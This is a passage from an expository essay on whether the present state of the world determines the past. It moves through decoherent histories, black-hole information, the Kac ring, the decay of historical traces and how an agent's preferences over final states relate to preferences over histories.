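Because the vectors ψ(*α*) are at right angles to each other, a measurement at the final time could give a separate result for each. If *R*(*α*) is the operation that picks out the result for *α*, then *R*(*α*)Ψ = ψ(*α*). The probability of this result is the squared length of ψ(*α*), which is *p*(*α*). Conversely, perfect records at the final time imply that the histories decohere.

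An agent that assigns a utility *U*(*α*) to each history in the set can therefore assign the same utility to the matching final record without changing the expected utility. This is a quantum version of the earlier translation from *U* to *u*, and it doesn't require the events to be deterministic. But the records are only formal, and the measurement that would read them depends on the initial state.

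In a simple case, a qubit near a double slit starts at 0 and flips only if an electron goes through the right-hand slit. The two paths leave the qubit in different states, so they no longer interfere, and reading the qubit afterward shows which slit the electron went through.

### Counting the bits

Halliwell also asks how much information the surroundings have to store. Suppose we ask which of *A* regions a particle is in at each of *n* times. By the same counting as for an agent's actions, there are *A*ⁿ possible histories, and describing one takes *n* log₂ *A* bits. The particle's last position is still there at the end, so the environment typically needs to record only the earlier ones. If it has *B* distinguishable records, then

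*B* ≥ *A*ⁿ⁻¹.

With 1,024 regions and 11 times, for example, describing a history takes 110 bits, and the environment must store at least 100 of them.

He conjectures that the number of bits needed to describe a set of decoherent histories is about equal to the number of bits that go into the environment. He checks this in a model where a particle passes a series of two-state detectors, each of which switches on for a moment and flips if the particle is there. The histories decohere exactly, and the two bit counts match. In a second model, the particle interacts with a set of oscillators. Each oscillator stores one frequency component of the particle's path in its own final position and momentum, so no single oscillator records where the particle was at a given moment.

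In *Decoherence and Records for the Case of a Scattering Environment*, Dodd and Halliwell examine a more realistic process in which light particles bounce off a thin gas of heavier ones. Each light particle interacts briefly and then moves away freely, carrying information about how the heavier particles were distributed.

If the initial state is mixed, meaning that it is a probability distribution over several quantum states, Halliwell finds that records may still exist but must be imperfect. Suppose the qubit beside the two slits has a 90% chance of starting at 0 and a 10% chance of starting at 1. The two paths still leave it in opposite states, so they don't interfere. But someone who reads the qubit and assumes that it started at 0 will be wrong about the slit 10% of the time. If the qubit is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, the paths still don't interfere, but the qubit contains no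 information about which path was taken.

A matched partner elsewhere may supply what is missing, as in Riedel and colleagues' example. But the universe as a whole has no such partner, so the theorem guarantees a perfect record only if the universe began in a pure state.

### One click, several pasts

Even a pure initial state doesn't give the present a unique past. In *Some Recent Developments in the Decoherent Histories Approach to Quantum Theory*, Halliwell describes an example from Omnès in which a radioactive atom emits a particle as a spherical wave and a detector on one side later clicks. In one set of histories, the particle was almost certainly on the straight line between the atom and the detector before the click. In another, it was certainly still a spherical wave spreading in all directions. Both sets decohere, at least approximately, and fit the same initial state and click,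 but no single decoherent set contains both descriptions.

Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent argued in 1996 that this is a serious flaw. The formalism permits a vast number of sets, most of which look nothing like the everyday world, and it has no rule for choosing among them. They concluded that quantum theory cannot make unconditional statements about the past or the future without an additional principle that selects a set.

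Kent later pointed out an even stranger kind of conflict. In a well-known example from Yakir Aharonov and Lev Vaidman, a particle starts in a superposition of three boxes, with an amplitude of 1/√3 for each. A later measurement finds it in the state with amplitudes 1/√3, 1/√3 and −1/√3. The boxes contribute 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3 to the amplitude for this result. If we ask only whether the particle was in box 1, the contributions of boxes 2 and 3 cancel, so it must have been in box 1. But if we ask only whether it was in box 2, the contributions of boxes 1 and 3 cancel, so it must have been in box 2.

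Griffiths and Hartle replied that the theory never implies that the particle was in both boxes. Griffiths requires any chain of reasoning to stay within one decoherent set, and no such set contains both conclusions along with the initial and final states. Hartle accepted that present data are compatible with many pasts, and thought we should judge a reconstruction of the past by its usefulness. Halliwell's example is a photograph of a particle's track, in which we can infer the path from three dots and use it to predict where the other dots are.

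This reply shows that the theory is consistent, but the theory still doesn't single out one account of what happened, which is what troubled Dowker and Kent. This is only a limited problem for the translation of preferences. An agent that cares whether someone lied has already specified the question, and air, light and brains make the answers decohere. We can then assign its utilities to final records in the usual way. But the translation isn't unique, since the same final result in the three-box example can stand for "it was in box 1" or "it was in box 2". An agent that cared about both facts would have no single set of probabilities for weighing them.

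### Worlds, particles and jumps

Physicists disagree about what happens when a measurement turns a superposition into a single observed result. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state of the universe always follows the Schrödinger equation, and all the possible results occur, in branches that no longer interact. The present quantum state therefore fixes all the past ones, but it includes branches that we can't observe.

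Suppose a qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and a second qubit, which starts at 0, copies it. The result is an equal superposition of 00 and 11. If we reverse the copying, we recover the original superposition. But if we take only the branch 00 and reverse the copying, we get a first qubit at 0 instead of the superposition it started in. So even a perfect description of our branch wouldn't let us calculate the earlier quantum state by running the laws backward, though the records in the branch might still show which events led to that branch.

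*Quantum retrodiction* (2021) draws a similar distinction between time reversal, which takes the evolved state back to the initial state, and retrodiction, which works backward from the state assigned to a measurement result. The two procedures generally lead to different earlier states.

Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm proposed in 1952, comes closest to the classical picture. Particles always have definite positions, and the quantum wave guides their motion. The wave and the positions at one time determine both at every other time, so the complete present fixes a single history. But the philosopher David Wallace argues that extensions of the theory don't yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics. One extension, by John Bell, gives up determinism.

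If collapse theories are right, the present doesn't fix the past. When a measurement physically changes a superposition into a single result, a qubit with a 50% chance of 0 and a qubit with a 90% chance of 0 can end up in exactly the same state. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber developed a theory in the 1980s in which collapses happen without any measurement. Each particle's wave shrinks around a random point once every few hundred million years on average, and in a large object this happens to some particle or other millions of times a second. Someone who knew exactly when and where a collapse occurred could undo its effect mathematically. But as with the bit whose flips came from outside, the present state doesn't contain this information, so many different pasts could have led to it.

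The present would still fix the past despite random jumps if histories branched but never merged. *Cosmological Quantum Jump Dynamics II. The Retrodictive Universe* (2003) proposes a quantum universe of this kind, with random jumps toward the future but deterministic laws toward the past. The standard collapse theories don't have this feature.

### Light that never comes back

The physicist Jürg Fröhlich thinks quantum theory, correctly formulated, prevents the present from fixing the past. In *Irreversibility and the Arrow of Time* (2022), he argues that information about past states dissipates unless something records it. If nobody observed the earlier states of a system, its present state usually doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct them.

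In *The quantum mechanics of experiments*, Fröhlich and Pizzo (2026) consider a system that is isolated from outside influences but can send out photons or gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Some of these escape toward the horizon of the universe or of a black hole, and no device in the system can ever retrieve the information they carry. The set of events that could still occur in the system therefore shrinks over time. Fröhlich calls this the principle of diminishing potentialities.

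In this approach, a quantum state gives probabilities only for events that can still happen. When the set of possible events shrinks, even a pure state generally becomes mixed when restricted to the events that remain. Under certain conditions, the restricted state splits into alternatives that no longer interfere, and one of them occurs at random with the usual quantum probabilities. The resulting tree of possible histories resembles the branches of many-worlds, but *Principle of Diminishing Potentialities in Large N Algebras* (2025) stresses that only one of these histories occurs.

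One can prove the principle for the quantum theory of light and charged particles. The proof uses a precise version of the fact that, in three-dimensional space, a flash of light moves outward as a shell and leaves no wave behind it. The principle fails for massive matter that doesn't interact with any massless particles, and Fröhlich and Pizzo conclude that measuring such matter would be impossible.

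The random selection is more controversial. Fröhlich admits that his view isn't widely accepted, and a rigorous version currently requires time to move in discrete steps. Someone who accepts unitary evolution can agree that escaped light is beyond our reach but deny that its information is gone, since a complete slice of the universe still contains the light. Fröhlich leaves the light out of the state because it can no longer affect anything in the system. So he and his opponents partly disagree about what counts as a complete state.

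### What black holes do with information

Black holes raise a similar problem, even on a slice that includes everything. Stephen Hawking argued in the 1970s that a black hole slowly evaporates by giving off radiation that depends on very little besides its mass, charge and rotation. If it evaporates completely and only this radiation remains, the final state could be the same whether an encyclopedia or an equal mass of sand fell in long ago, and the present would no longer fix the past.

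By 2025, most specialists expected that information escapes from an evaporating black hole. One reason is holography, an equivalence between gravity in certain spacetimes and an ordinary quantum theory without gravity, whose evolution is unitary. Another is a series of calculations from 2019 onward. If information escapes, the entanglement between the black hole and its radiation should first grow and then shrink back to zero, and the calculations reproduced this rise and fall. But they didn't produce an agreed account of how the radiation carries the information, and the best-understood cases of holography involve spacetimes unlike ours.

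Work from 2026 continues to treat horizons as places where information becomes inaccessible. Fröhlich and Pizzo include black holes among the places their lost photons go, and *Adapted Fröhlich-Pizzo Model for Horizon-Induced Decoherence* (2026) extends their approach to the loss of quantum interference at horizons. Neither claim settles whether black hole evaporation destroys information, because information can be inaccessible without being destroyed.

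For preferences about a date such as 2050, the answer makes little practical difference, because a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. Until then, a slice of spacetime can pass through the black hole's interior and include whatever fell in.

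## How much of the past survives in what can be observed

Even where the laws of physics let the complete present determine the past, people observe only its macrostate, a coarse description that microstates with very different pasts can share. Anyone who wants to judge history by what they can observe needs to know how much of that history the macrostate retains.

### A thousand balls on a ring

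In the 1950s, the mathematician Mark Kac invented a model simple enough for this question to have an exact answer. Gottwald and Oliver (2009) use it in *Boltzmann’s dilemma* to explain how reversible laws can lead to behavior that looks irreversible. Suppose 1,000 balls sit at evenly spaced sites on a ring, and 100 of the 1,000 links between neighboring sites, chosen at random, carry markers that never move. At each step, every ball moves one site clockwise, and any ball that crosses a marker switches from white to black or from black to white.

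If all the balls start white, 100 of them turn black at the first step, leaving 800 more white balls than black. At the second step, we would expect about 90 of the 900 white balls to turn black and 10 of the 100 black ones to turn white, so the white surplus falls to about 640. In general, if a fraction μ of the links have markers and each color meets its fair share of them, the surplus Δ after *t* steps is

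Δ(*t*) = (1 − 2μ)ᵗ Δ(0).

Here μ is 0.1, so the surplus is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. Suppose an observer knows that the balls started either all white or all black, with equal probability, and guesses that the starting color was whichever is in the majority now.

| Steps | Expected white surplus after a white start | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 410 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 168 | over 99% |
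| 16 | 28 | about 66% |
| 32 | 1 | about 50% |

If we colored 1,000 balls at random, one color would typically outnumber the other by about √1,000, or 32. By the sixteenth step, the expected surplus is smaller than that, so we can no longer tell from the count whether the ring started all white or has always been a random mixture. The surplus also depends on where the markers are, and at step 16 it typically differs from its expected value by about 67.

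The formula assumes that the balls' colors are unrelated to the positions of the markers ahead of them. Ludwig Boltzmann made a similar assumption about colliding molecules. Gottwald and Oliver show that if each link independently has a one-in-ten chance of a marker, the formula gives the correct average for the first 1,000 steps. If there are exactly 100 markers instead, the average surplus at step 16 is slightly lower, about 26.

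But the colors are closely related to the markers. To find out how any ball started, we can count the markers on the sixteen links behind it and reverse its color if the number is odd. Doing this for every ball shows that all 1,000 started white. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes the loss of the surplus as a buildup of hidden correlations between balls and markers that a count of the colors ignores. The colors alone aren't enough, because after one step they are consistent with any starting colors, given a suitable arrangement of markers.

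We can also recover the ring's original state after *t* steps by reversing its motion for *t* more, as *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019) points out. A ring that turned gray over sixteen steps would become all white again after sixteen in reverse. If we had instead colored the balls at random and happened to get the same count, reversing the ring would almost certainly leave it gray. Counting colors can't distinguish these two rings, even though they have different pasts.

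About 2⁹⁹⁴ arrangements of the colors have 514 white balls and 486 black ones, while only one arrangement is all white. *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* distinguishes two kinds of entropy. Boltzmann entropy rises as an ice cube melts. Gibbs entropy measures our uncertainty about the exact microstate, and it stays constant in an isolated system. On the ring, the Boltzmann entropy of the colors rises from 0 to about 994 bits in sixteen steps. But someone who knew every color and marker at the start could still calculate them all after those steps.

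After 1,000 steps, every ball has crossed all 100 markers and is back where it began. Each ball has changed color an even number of times, so the whole ring is white. With an odd number of markers, the ring would be all black and would need another lap to return to white. Since the ring's states repeat after at most two laps, no quantity can keep increasing forever, as *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) observes. The surplus grows again before the return, and its average at step 984 is the same as at step 16.

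### What processing can't add

The color count at step 500 is almost useless as evidence about the start, but the count at step 1,000 matches the starting count exactly. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, because the later count is not computed from the earlier count alone.

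The theorem concerns three quantities, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, where *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. Anyone who already knows *Y* then learns nothing more about *Z* by finding out *X*. We can write this as *X* → *Y* → *Z*, and the inequality is

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that Strasberg uses to define redundant records. In symbols,

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))],

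where the sum is over all pairs of values.

Let *X* be the ring's starting color, *Y* its complete present state and *Z* the present count. If white and black starts are equally likely, *X* carries one bit of information. The complete state always retains that bit, but the count retains only roughly a tenth of it at step 16. No analysis of the count can extract more, so an observer who wants more has to look at something else, such as the markers.

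The inequality doesn't apply to the counts at steps 0, 500 and 1,000, because the markers and the positions of the colors also connect the first count to the last, not just the middle count. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) explains that once we know the complete present state of a system of this kind, its past doesn't help us predict its future, but it may still help if we know only part of the state. Ara, James and Crutchfield (2015), in *The Elusive Present*, study information that the past and future of a process share but a measurement of the present doesn't show. They report that the measured present of a randomly chosen structured process almost never captures all the dependence between its past and future.

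The inequality also allows a coarse description to keep all the information someone wants. A log that correctly records whether a dam held all winter fully answers that question, though it leaves out nearly everything else about the winter. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, also warn against concluding that we must know less about older events than about recent ones. Suppose an ancient ancestor has a hundred living descendants, and only two of them descend from a particular later ancestor. Those two can't provide more information about the ancient ancestor than about the later one, since everything they inherited came through the later one. But all hundred together may provide more information about the ancient ancestor than about the later one.

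### Traces that fade

Sober and Steel study systems that change partly by chance, such as populations of animals. They use a theorem that applies when the probabilities of moving between states are fixed, each state can eventually lead to every other, the system isn't locked into a regular cycle, and the next state depends on earlier ones only through the current one. Under these conditions, the mutual information between past and present falls toward zero exponentially fast as the time between them grows. The theorem doesn't apply to the Kac ring because the ring's exact states follow a fixed cycle.

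Suppose an event leaves a trace that reads 0 or 1. The trace starts out correct but has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. After *t* steps, its correlation with the event is 0.98ᵗ, and the chance that it still reads correctly is (1 + 0.98ᵗ)/2. After 100 steps, the correlation is about 0.13 and the trace is right 57% of the time. But if the event left 1,000 such traces and they flip independently, about 566 of them will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 cases.

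| Steps | Correlation | One trace is right | Majority of 1,000 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 99.999% |
| 200 | 0.018 | 51% | 71% |
| 300 | 0.002 | 50% | 53% |

So having many traces delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The number of traces would have to double about every 17 steps to keep the majority equally reliable. At step 200, it would take about 57,000 traces to match the reliability of 1,000 at step 100.

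As before, an agent that scores outcomes by records with an error rate of at most ε can misrank two options only if their expected utilities are within 2ε*D*, where *D* is the utility at stake. At step 100, that margin is about 0.00002*D* with 1,000 traces and about 0.87*D* with one.

The traces also have to separate early. Suppose a single trace fades for 50 steps, then is copied 1,000 times, and the copies fade independently for another 50. The majority of the copies will almost certainly match what the original showed at step 50. But by then the original had only a 68% chance of being right, and by the data-processing inequality no number of later copies can improve on that. Sober and Steel make a similar comparison between family trees. For a trait with two forms and equal chances of changing in either direction, living species provide more information about a shared ancestor if their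 lines all split from it at once than if they split in stages. This can fail for traits with five or more forms.

Even a reliable trace may leave the past in doubt. In one of Sober and Steel's examples, a system that was in state 0 has a 96% chance of being in state 0 now, and a system that was in state 1 has only a 2% chance. Finding the system in state 0 is therefore strong evidence, favoring a past state of 0 over 1 by 48 to 1. But if the prior probability of a past state of 0 was only 1%, the past state is still about twice as likely to have been 1.

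Some processes preserve information forever. In a population where one individual copies itself and one dies at each step, a trait with no effect on survival eventually either spreads to everyone or disappears, and without mutations it stays that way. Suppose everyone in a population of twenty now has the trait. Even if we ask about the distant past, this favors the hypothesis that all twenty had it over the hypothesis that only one did by 20 to 1. If individuals without the trait are 10% less fit, the ratio falls to about 9 to 1, because the trait is more likely to spread from one individual to everyone. If those individuals are 10% fitter, it rises to about 57 to 1.

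Charles Darwin made a similar point about common ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins are so useful in water that the resemblance is poor evidence of a shared ancestor. The same reasoning applies to human records. An inspector learns little from a clean safety report if the factory would have produced one whatever happened.

### Broken windows and dinosaur colors

Philosophers of science disagree about how often real events leave enough traces to reconstruct them. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that most past events leave far more traces than are needed. When a baseball breaks a window, a few scattered pieces of glass are enough to infer what happened, and many different small sets of pieces would do equally well. Erasing all evidence of a crime is much harder than not committing it, because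 the criminal has to deal with footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin, disturbed dust and light already on its way into space, and removing one of these doesn't remove the others.

Following David Lewis, Cleland calls this pattern the asymmetry of overdetermination. Many separate sets of present traces are each enough to establish a past event, whereas a local event today rarely settles what will happen later. A short circuit doesn't guarantee a house fire, for instance, because there may be a sprinkler. Cleland's main scientific example is the asteroid that struck Earth about 65 million years ago. Geologists found unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of sediment from that time, and later found quartz with a kind of damage known only from impact craters and nuclear test sites. The layer also contains tiny glass droplets and large amounts of soot. Cleland thinks the case for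 an impact would have been excellent even without the iridium.

Lewis held that an event's traces and the laws of nature together suffice for the event. Taken literally, that seems too strong for a handful of glass, which someone could have put there. Cleland allows a weaker version, in which small collections of traces only make an event very probable. Lewis's version also allows traces that are too small, scattered or complicated for any human to decode, and these don't help an agent that can use only readable records.

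The philosopher Derek Turner argued that processes which destroy information are so common that little follows from Cleland's asymmetry. He gave the colors of dinosaurs as an example of something paleontologists would never discover. Scientists had assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive fossilization, according to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*. But in 2008, Jakob Vinther and colleagues reported preserved granules of the pigment melanin in a fossil bird feather from the age of the dinosaurs. Many dinosaurs also had feathers, so the discovery gave scientists a way to work out some of their colors. The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* reports that colleagues at first thought Vinther's idea was a whim and that the results are still disputed.

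In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland uses the feather to distinguish information that has degraded from information that no longer exists. Better instruments can recover degraded information. For example, geophysicists located the asteroid's crater under a kilometer of younger rock from a circular gravity anomaly. This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the new instruments measure more of the present state than the old ones did. Cleland accepts that some traces may disappear altogether, but suspects that this happens much less often than Turner believes.

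Turner reconsidered his failed prediction in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015). He argued that the discovery matters less to the wider dispute than it seems to, and that it is hard to find a rule for such predictions that would have prevented his mistake without being too cautious. He has a point about the wider dispute, because one surprising recovery is a reason to be slow to call a fact lost but doesn't show that most facts are recoverable.

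Much of the disagreement between Cleland and Turner arises because they are thinking about different kinds of fact. Cleland's claim fits large events that affected many things independently, such as an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. It also fits facts about whole species, as in the earlier example of *Tyrannosaurus* fossils. Turner's claim fits particular, small events with few effects, such as which of two dinosaurs drank first at a river one morning. No instrument can settle that unless something at the river preserved the difference. The lie that the woman of seventy told her brother is also a small event with few effects. If she had told it in a television interview, it would have left more independent traces, as an asteroid impact does.

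Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, thinks the debate puts too much weight on what nature preserves, because historical knowledge also depends on how people produce, store and manage data. A fossil may survive for 70 million years and then lose much of its value as evidence because the collector did not record which layer of rock it came from.

### Why nobody can run the molecules backward

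If records of an event are gone, someone might hope to measure the present microstate and calculate backward. On the Kac ring, this calculation would tolerate some mistakes. If an observer misread the colors of ten balls at step 16, the reconstruction would start with ten black balls and 990 white ones. Misreading one marker would give the wrong starting color only for the sixteen balls that had crossed that link. So a macrostate can lose its connection to the past even in a system where small errors stay small.

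In a gas, small errors grow exponentially. When two round molecules collide, a slight sideways shift in one of them changes the angle at which it bounces off, and by the next collision the change in angle has become a much larger shift. A molecule in ordinary air travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by a factor of about 200. If the error starts at δ₀, then after *n* collisions it is about

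δₙ = δ₀ × 200ⁿ.

An error of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a molecule's diameter in the position of an air molecule grows to a full diameter after about 43 collisions. After that, the calculation no longer shows which molecules hit each other. An air molecule has several billion collisions a second, so the error grows this large in less than a hundred-millionth of a second. Measuring every position to ten more decimal places would extend the calculation by only four or five collisions. The laws are the same in reverse, so errors grow just as quickly when we calculate the past.

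Influences from outside the gas matter for the same reason. Early in the twentieth century, the mathematician Émile Borel estimated that moving a gram of matter by a centimeter on Sirius would soon make a calculation of the molecules in a gas on Earth useless. The movement changes gravity here by a tiny amount, but enough to start an error about as large as the one in the example above. In 1978, the physicist Michael Berry estimated that a calculation of the motion of oxygen molecules would fail after about 56 collisions if it left out the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. For billiard balls, leaving out the gravity of a person standing near the table would spoil the calculation after about nine collisions.

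Relativity implies that reconstructing a room as it was forty years ago requires the state of everything within forty light-years. Borel's and Berry's estimates show that even the distant parts make a practical difference, at least if the goal is to recover the paths of individual molecules.

In quantum theory, an error in the state doesn't grow as it does for classical molecules, because unitary evolution keeps two nearly identical states equally close. But no measurement can reveal the unknown quantum state of a single system, and no one can measure the position and speed of an air molecule precisely enough to trace it back through more than a collision or two. An observer inside the system would also have to measure its own memory as part of the state.

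Records avoid these difficulties because reading one doesn't require tracking its molecules. The atoms in the iridium layer have been jostling one another for 65 million years, and nobody could calculate where any of them was even a second ago. Geologists only had to measure how much iridium the layer contained.

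## What counts as a state for an agent inside the world

The theorem about agents that care only about final states assumes that the agent sees the whole state. As the reply to Byrnes in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* pointed out, no real agent sees the whole state at the microscopic level. Modeling real agents requires adding uncertainty about the current state, which turns the MDP into a POMDP. This breaks the proof and also affects what a preference about a state can mean.

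### Choosing without seeing the state

Ivanov (2025), in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, calls it unrealistic to assume that a learning agent can access the exact state of the world. Baisero, in *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, includes probabilities for the starting state in the formal definition of a POMDP. The agent has to work out from its observations how likely each state is, and then choose an action based on those probabilities.

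Suppose a prize is in room A, and two visitors stand in the same spot in the hall. A guide has told the first visitor where the prize is, so she goes to A. The second has heard only a rumor that it's in room B, so he goes to B. Both want the prize and choose sensibly, but they make different choices from the same state of the building. In an MDP, a policy that picked A from one state and B from another, with both rooms available each time, could be optimal only if A and B were equally good. Here the visitors choose differently only because they have different information.

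Wentworth and Lorell accept that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof" of their theorem. The proof needs a value for each earlier state, but under uncertainty the value of standing in the hall depends on what the visitor believes. Uncertainty also gives an agent reasons to act that it wouldn't have if it already saw everything. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* mentions that an agent could use the state to store information for later. For example, a visitor might chalk a cross on the door of an empty room.

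Planning also becomes harder. A University of Edinburgh lecture on reinforcement learning cites a 2003 theorem by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, which implies that no algorithm can solve every planning problem in POMDPs that run forever. If a POMDP has a fixed end date and a finite number of actions and observations, the number of possible plans is finite, though usually too large to check them one by one.

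### The same score for every plan

Suppose one agent scores lawful histories with a utility function *U*. Another scores final microstates with the matching function *u*(*x*) = *U*(*h*(*x*)), where *h*(*x*) is the only lawful history that ends in *x*. Neither agent can see the microstate, but they assign the same probabilities. Each has made observations *o* and is considering a plan π, which specifies what to do after any further observation. The expected utility of the plan for the agent that cares about final microstates is

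Σₓ *P*(*x* | *o*, π) *u*(*x*) = Σₓ *P*(*x* | *o*, π) *U*(*h*(*x*)) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *o*, π) *U*(*h*).

The first two sums run over final microstates and the last over lawful histories. The first step uses the definition of *u*. The second step holds because each final microstate has exactly one lawful history, so the microstate and its history have the same probability. The last sum is the plan's expected utility for the agent that cares about histories. The two agents therefore give every plan the same score, whatever they have observed.

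For example, suppose an agent must twice choose whether to keep or flip a bit it can't see. It thinks the bit has a 70% chance of starting at 0, and it wants the bit to be 0 between the two moves. The complete final state consists of the bit and the agent's two-move program, which together determine what the bit was between the moves.

| Program | Final bit if the wish came true | Chance that it came true |
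|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep | 0 | 70% |
| Keep, flip | 1 | 70% |
| Flip, keep | 0 | 30% |
| Flip, flip | 1 | 30% |

This looks bizarre as a preference about the final state, because it favors a final bit of 0 after some programs and 1 after others. But an agent with this preference would keep the bit on the first move and be indifferent about the second, just like an agent that cares about the middle of the history.

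The argument requires the agent to assign probability only to lawful histories, so Ahmed's bet is still an exception for anyone who evaluates acts by imagining small miracles. Randomness in the agent's model is less of a problem. Armstrong (2018) shows in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that, for any finite number of turns, a POMDP is equivalent to a deterministic one in which the only uncertainty is about the initial state. If a door sticks on one attempt in ten, we can replace the chance with a hidden list, fixed at the start, of the attempts on which it will stick. No agent could tell the difference by acting and observing. The list makes the future determinate, but different histories can still lead to the same state unless the model also preserves the starting conditions and the agent's actions.

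If the argument's conditions hold, no observation of the two agents, in any situation, could show which of them cares about histories. At the level of microstates, classifying a preference as state-based or history-based therefore doesn't help predict behavior.

### Preferences relative to a description

The distinction between preferences over states and preferences over histories becomes meaningful again when we describe final states less finely. Let *m* be a rule that gives each microstate a label, such as the number of letters in a filing cabinet. A preference is state-based relative to *m* if the agent is indifferent between any two histories that end in states with the same label, and between any two gambles that give the labels the same probabilities. If the agent prefers one of two histories that end with the same label, its preference is history-based relative to *m*.

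Suppose the bit starts at 0 and the agent again keeps or flips it twice. A flag goes up at the first flip and stays up, and a tape that starts blank records each move. Whether a preference counts as state-based depends on which of the bit, the flag and the tape *m* includes.

| What *m* includes | The bit ends at 0 | The bit was never 1 | The agent flipped, then kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | state-based | history-based | history-based |
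| Bit and flag | state-based | state-based | history-based |
| Bit and tape | state-based | state-based | state-based |

Every preference is state-based relative to *m* if *m* specifies the complete microstate, but if *m* gives all microstates the same label, the only state-based preference is complete indifference.

Useful descriptions are those an agent can track. The agent must have enough memory to represent the labels, and its observations and choices must affect the probabilities it assigns to them. It doesn't have to see the labels directly. A gardener can track whether the bulbs she plants in autumn will flower in spring, but not the motion of the air above the flower bed.

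In the comments on the toy theorem, keith_wynroe observed that people who talk about preferences over future states usually group microstates by the properties that interest them. The claim that an agent has preferences over those groups is stronger than the claim that it has preferences over states. Thornley likewise holds that we can't derive any predictions from a coherence argument until we specify what the agent's preferences are about.

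### Chess, swimming and figure skating

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give an axiom for indifference to the path. They begin with the standard axioms for expected utility, apply them to trajectories through a set of states, and add progressively stronger conditions. Suppose a commuter walks to the station through the park or along the road, and then goes to the office or the gym.

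| Condition | What it means for the commuter | Form of the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Standard axioms only | May prefer the gym after the park but the office after the road | One number for each trajectory |
| Memorylessness | Ranks the gym and the office the same way after either walk | A reward for each step and a factor that multiplies later rewards |
| Additivity | If the park and the gym are each better than the alternative, the two together beat the road and the office | A sum of rewards |
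| Path-obliviousness | Doesn't care about the walk at all | A difference between two states |

Under path-obliviousness, a trajectory from state *s* to state *s*′ has the utility

*u* = φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*),

where φ assigns a number to each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this fits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters. It doesn't fit gymnastics, diving or figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

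For trajectories with the same start, path-obliviousness is the same as being state-based relative to the model's states. When the starts differ, a path-oblivious agent may prefer a history in which it reaches the gym from far away to one in which it reaches the gym from next door, because its utility measures improvement. This preference doesn't affect its choices, because all its options begin where it actually started.

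The weaker condition of memorylessness is already a substantial restriction. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable that a state containing everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. Some researchers define a state as the set of all pasts that lead to the same predictions. But someone who wants never to have lied may refuse to tell a small lie if it would be her first, and tell it readily if she has lied before. If the earlier lie no longer affects what will happen, a state that is good enough for prediction can leave it out, and she then needs information beyond the state to choose.

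When a goal isn't memoryless, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more information about the past to the state. With enough of it, path-obliviousness no longer rules anything out, because different trajectories from the same start always end in different states.

### Whether to count the agent's memory

A complete description of a world with an agent in it covers both the agent's memory and everything else. We have to decide whether *m* should include the memory.

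If the state includes the agent's memory, and the agent never forgets, two histories that the agent remembers differently can't end in the same state. For example, a visitor who remembers entering by the side door is in a different final state from one who remembers entering by the front door, even if both are in the same prize room. The agent's possible memories form a tree, since each new observation or action adds a branch and no branches rejoin. Byrnes said the toy theorem becomes trivial in this situation.

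If *m* leaves out the agent's memory, the two visitors' paths merge into the same state. Whether *m* should include memory depends on what the agent wants. Someone who travels to Paris may want to remember the trip, in which case a description of her goals would be incomplete without her memories. A doctor who wants a patient to recover probably doesn't regard her own memory of the treatment as part of the goal.

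Real agents forget. Suppose an agent stores in one bit which door it used, and later resets the bit to 0 so that it can use it again. Relative to its memory, the two histories have now merged. In 1961, Rolf Landauer worked out the physical consequences of such a reset. Suppose that the surroundings can be in any of *W* microstates, whichever value the bit has. Before the reset, the bit and surroundings together have 2*W* possible microstates. Reversible laws keep all 2*W* of them distinct, but afterward the bit is always 0, so the surroundings must now have 2*W* possible microstates. Their entropy has risen by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature *T*, the reset therefore releases an amount of heat

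*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An agent that erased a year's record of one yes-or-no choice per second would have to release only about 10⁻¹³ joules. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 with a tiny bead in a laser trap and found that the heat approached it when they erased the bit slowly enough.

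A device can erase a bit without releasing this heat if a second copy of the bit exists. It can flip the first copy whenever the second is 1, which leaves the first at 0 in either case. The second copy still records the original value. Forgetting makes different histories end in the same state only if the description of that state leaves out wherever the information went.

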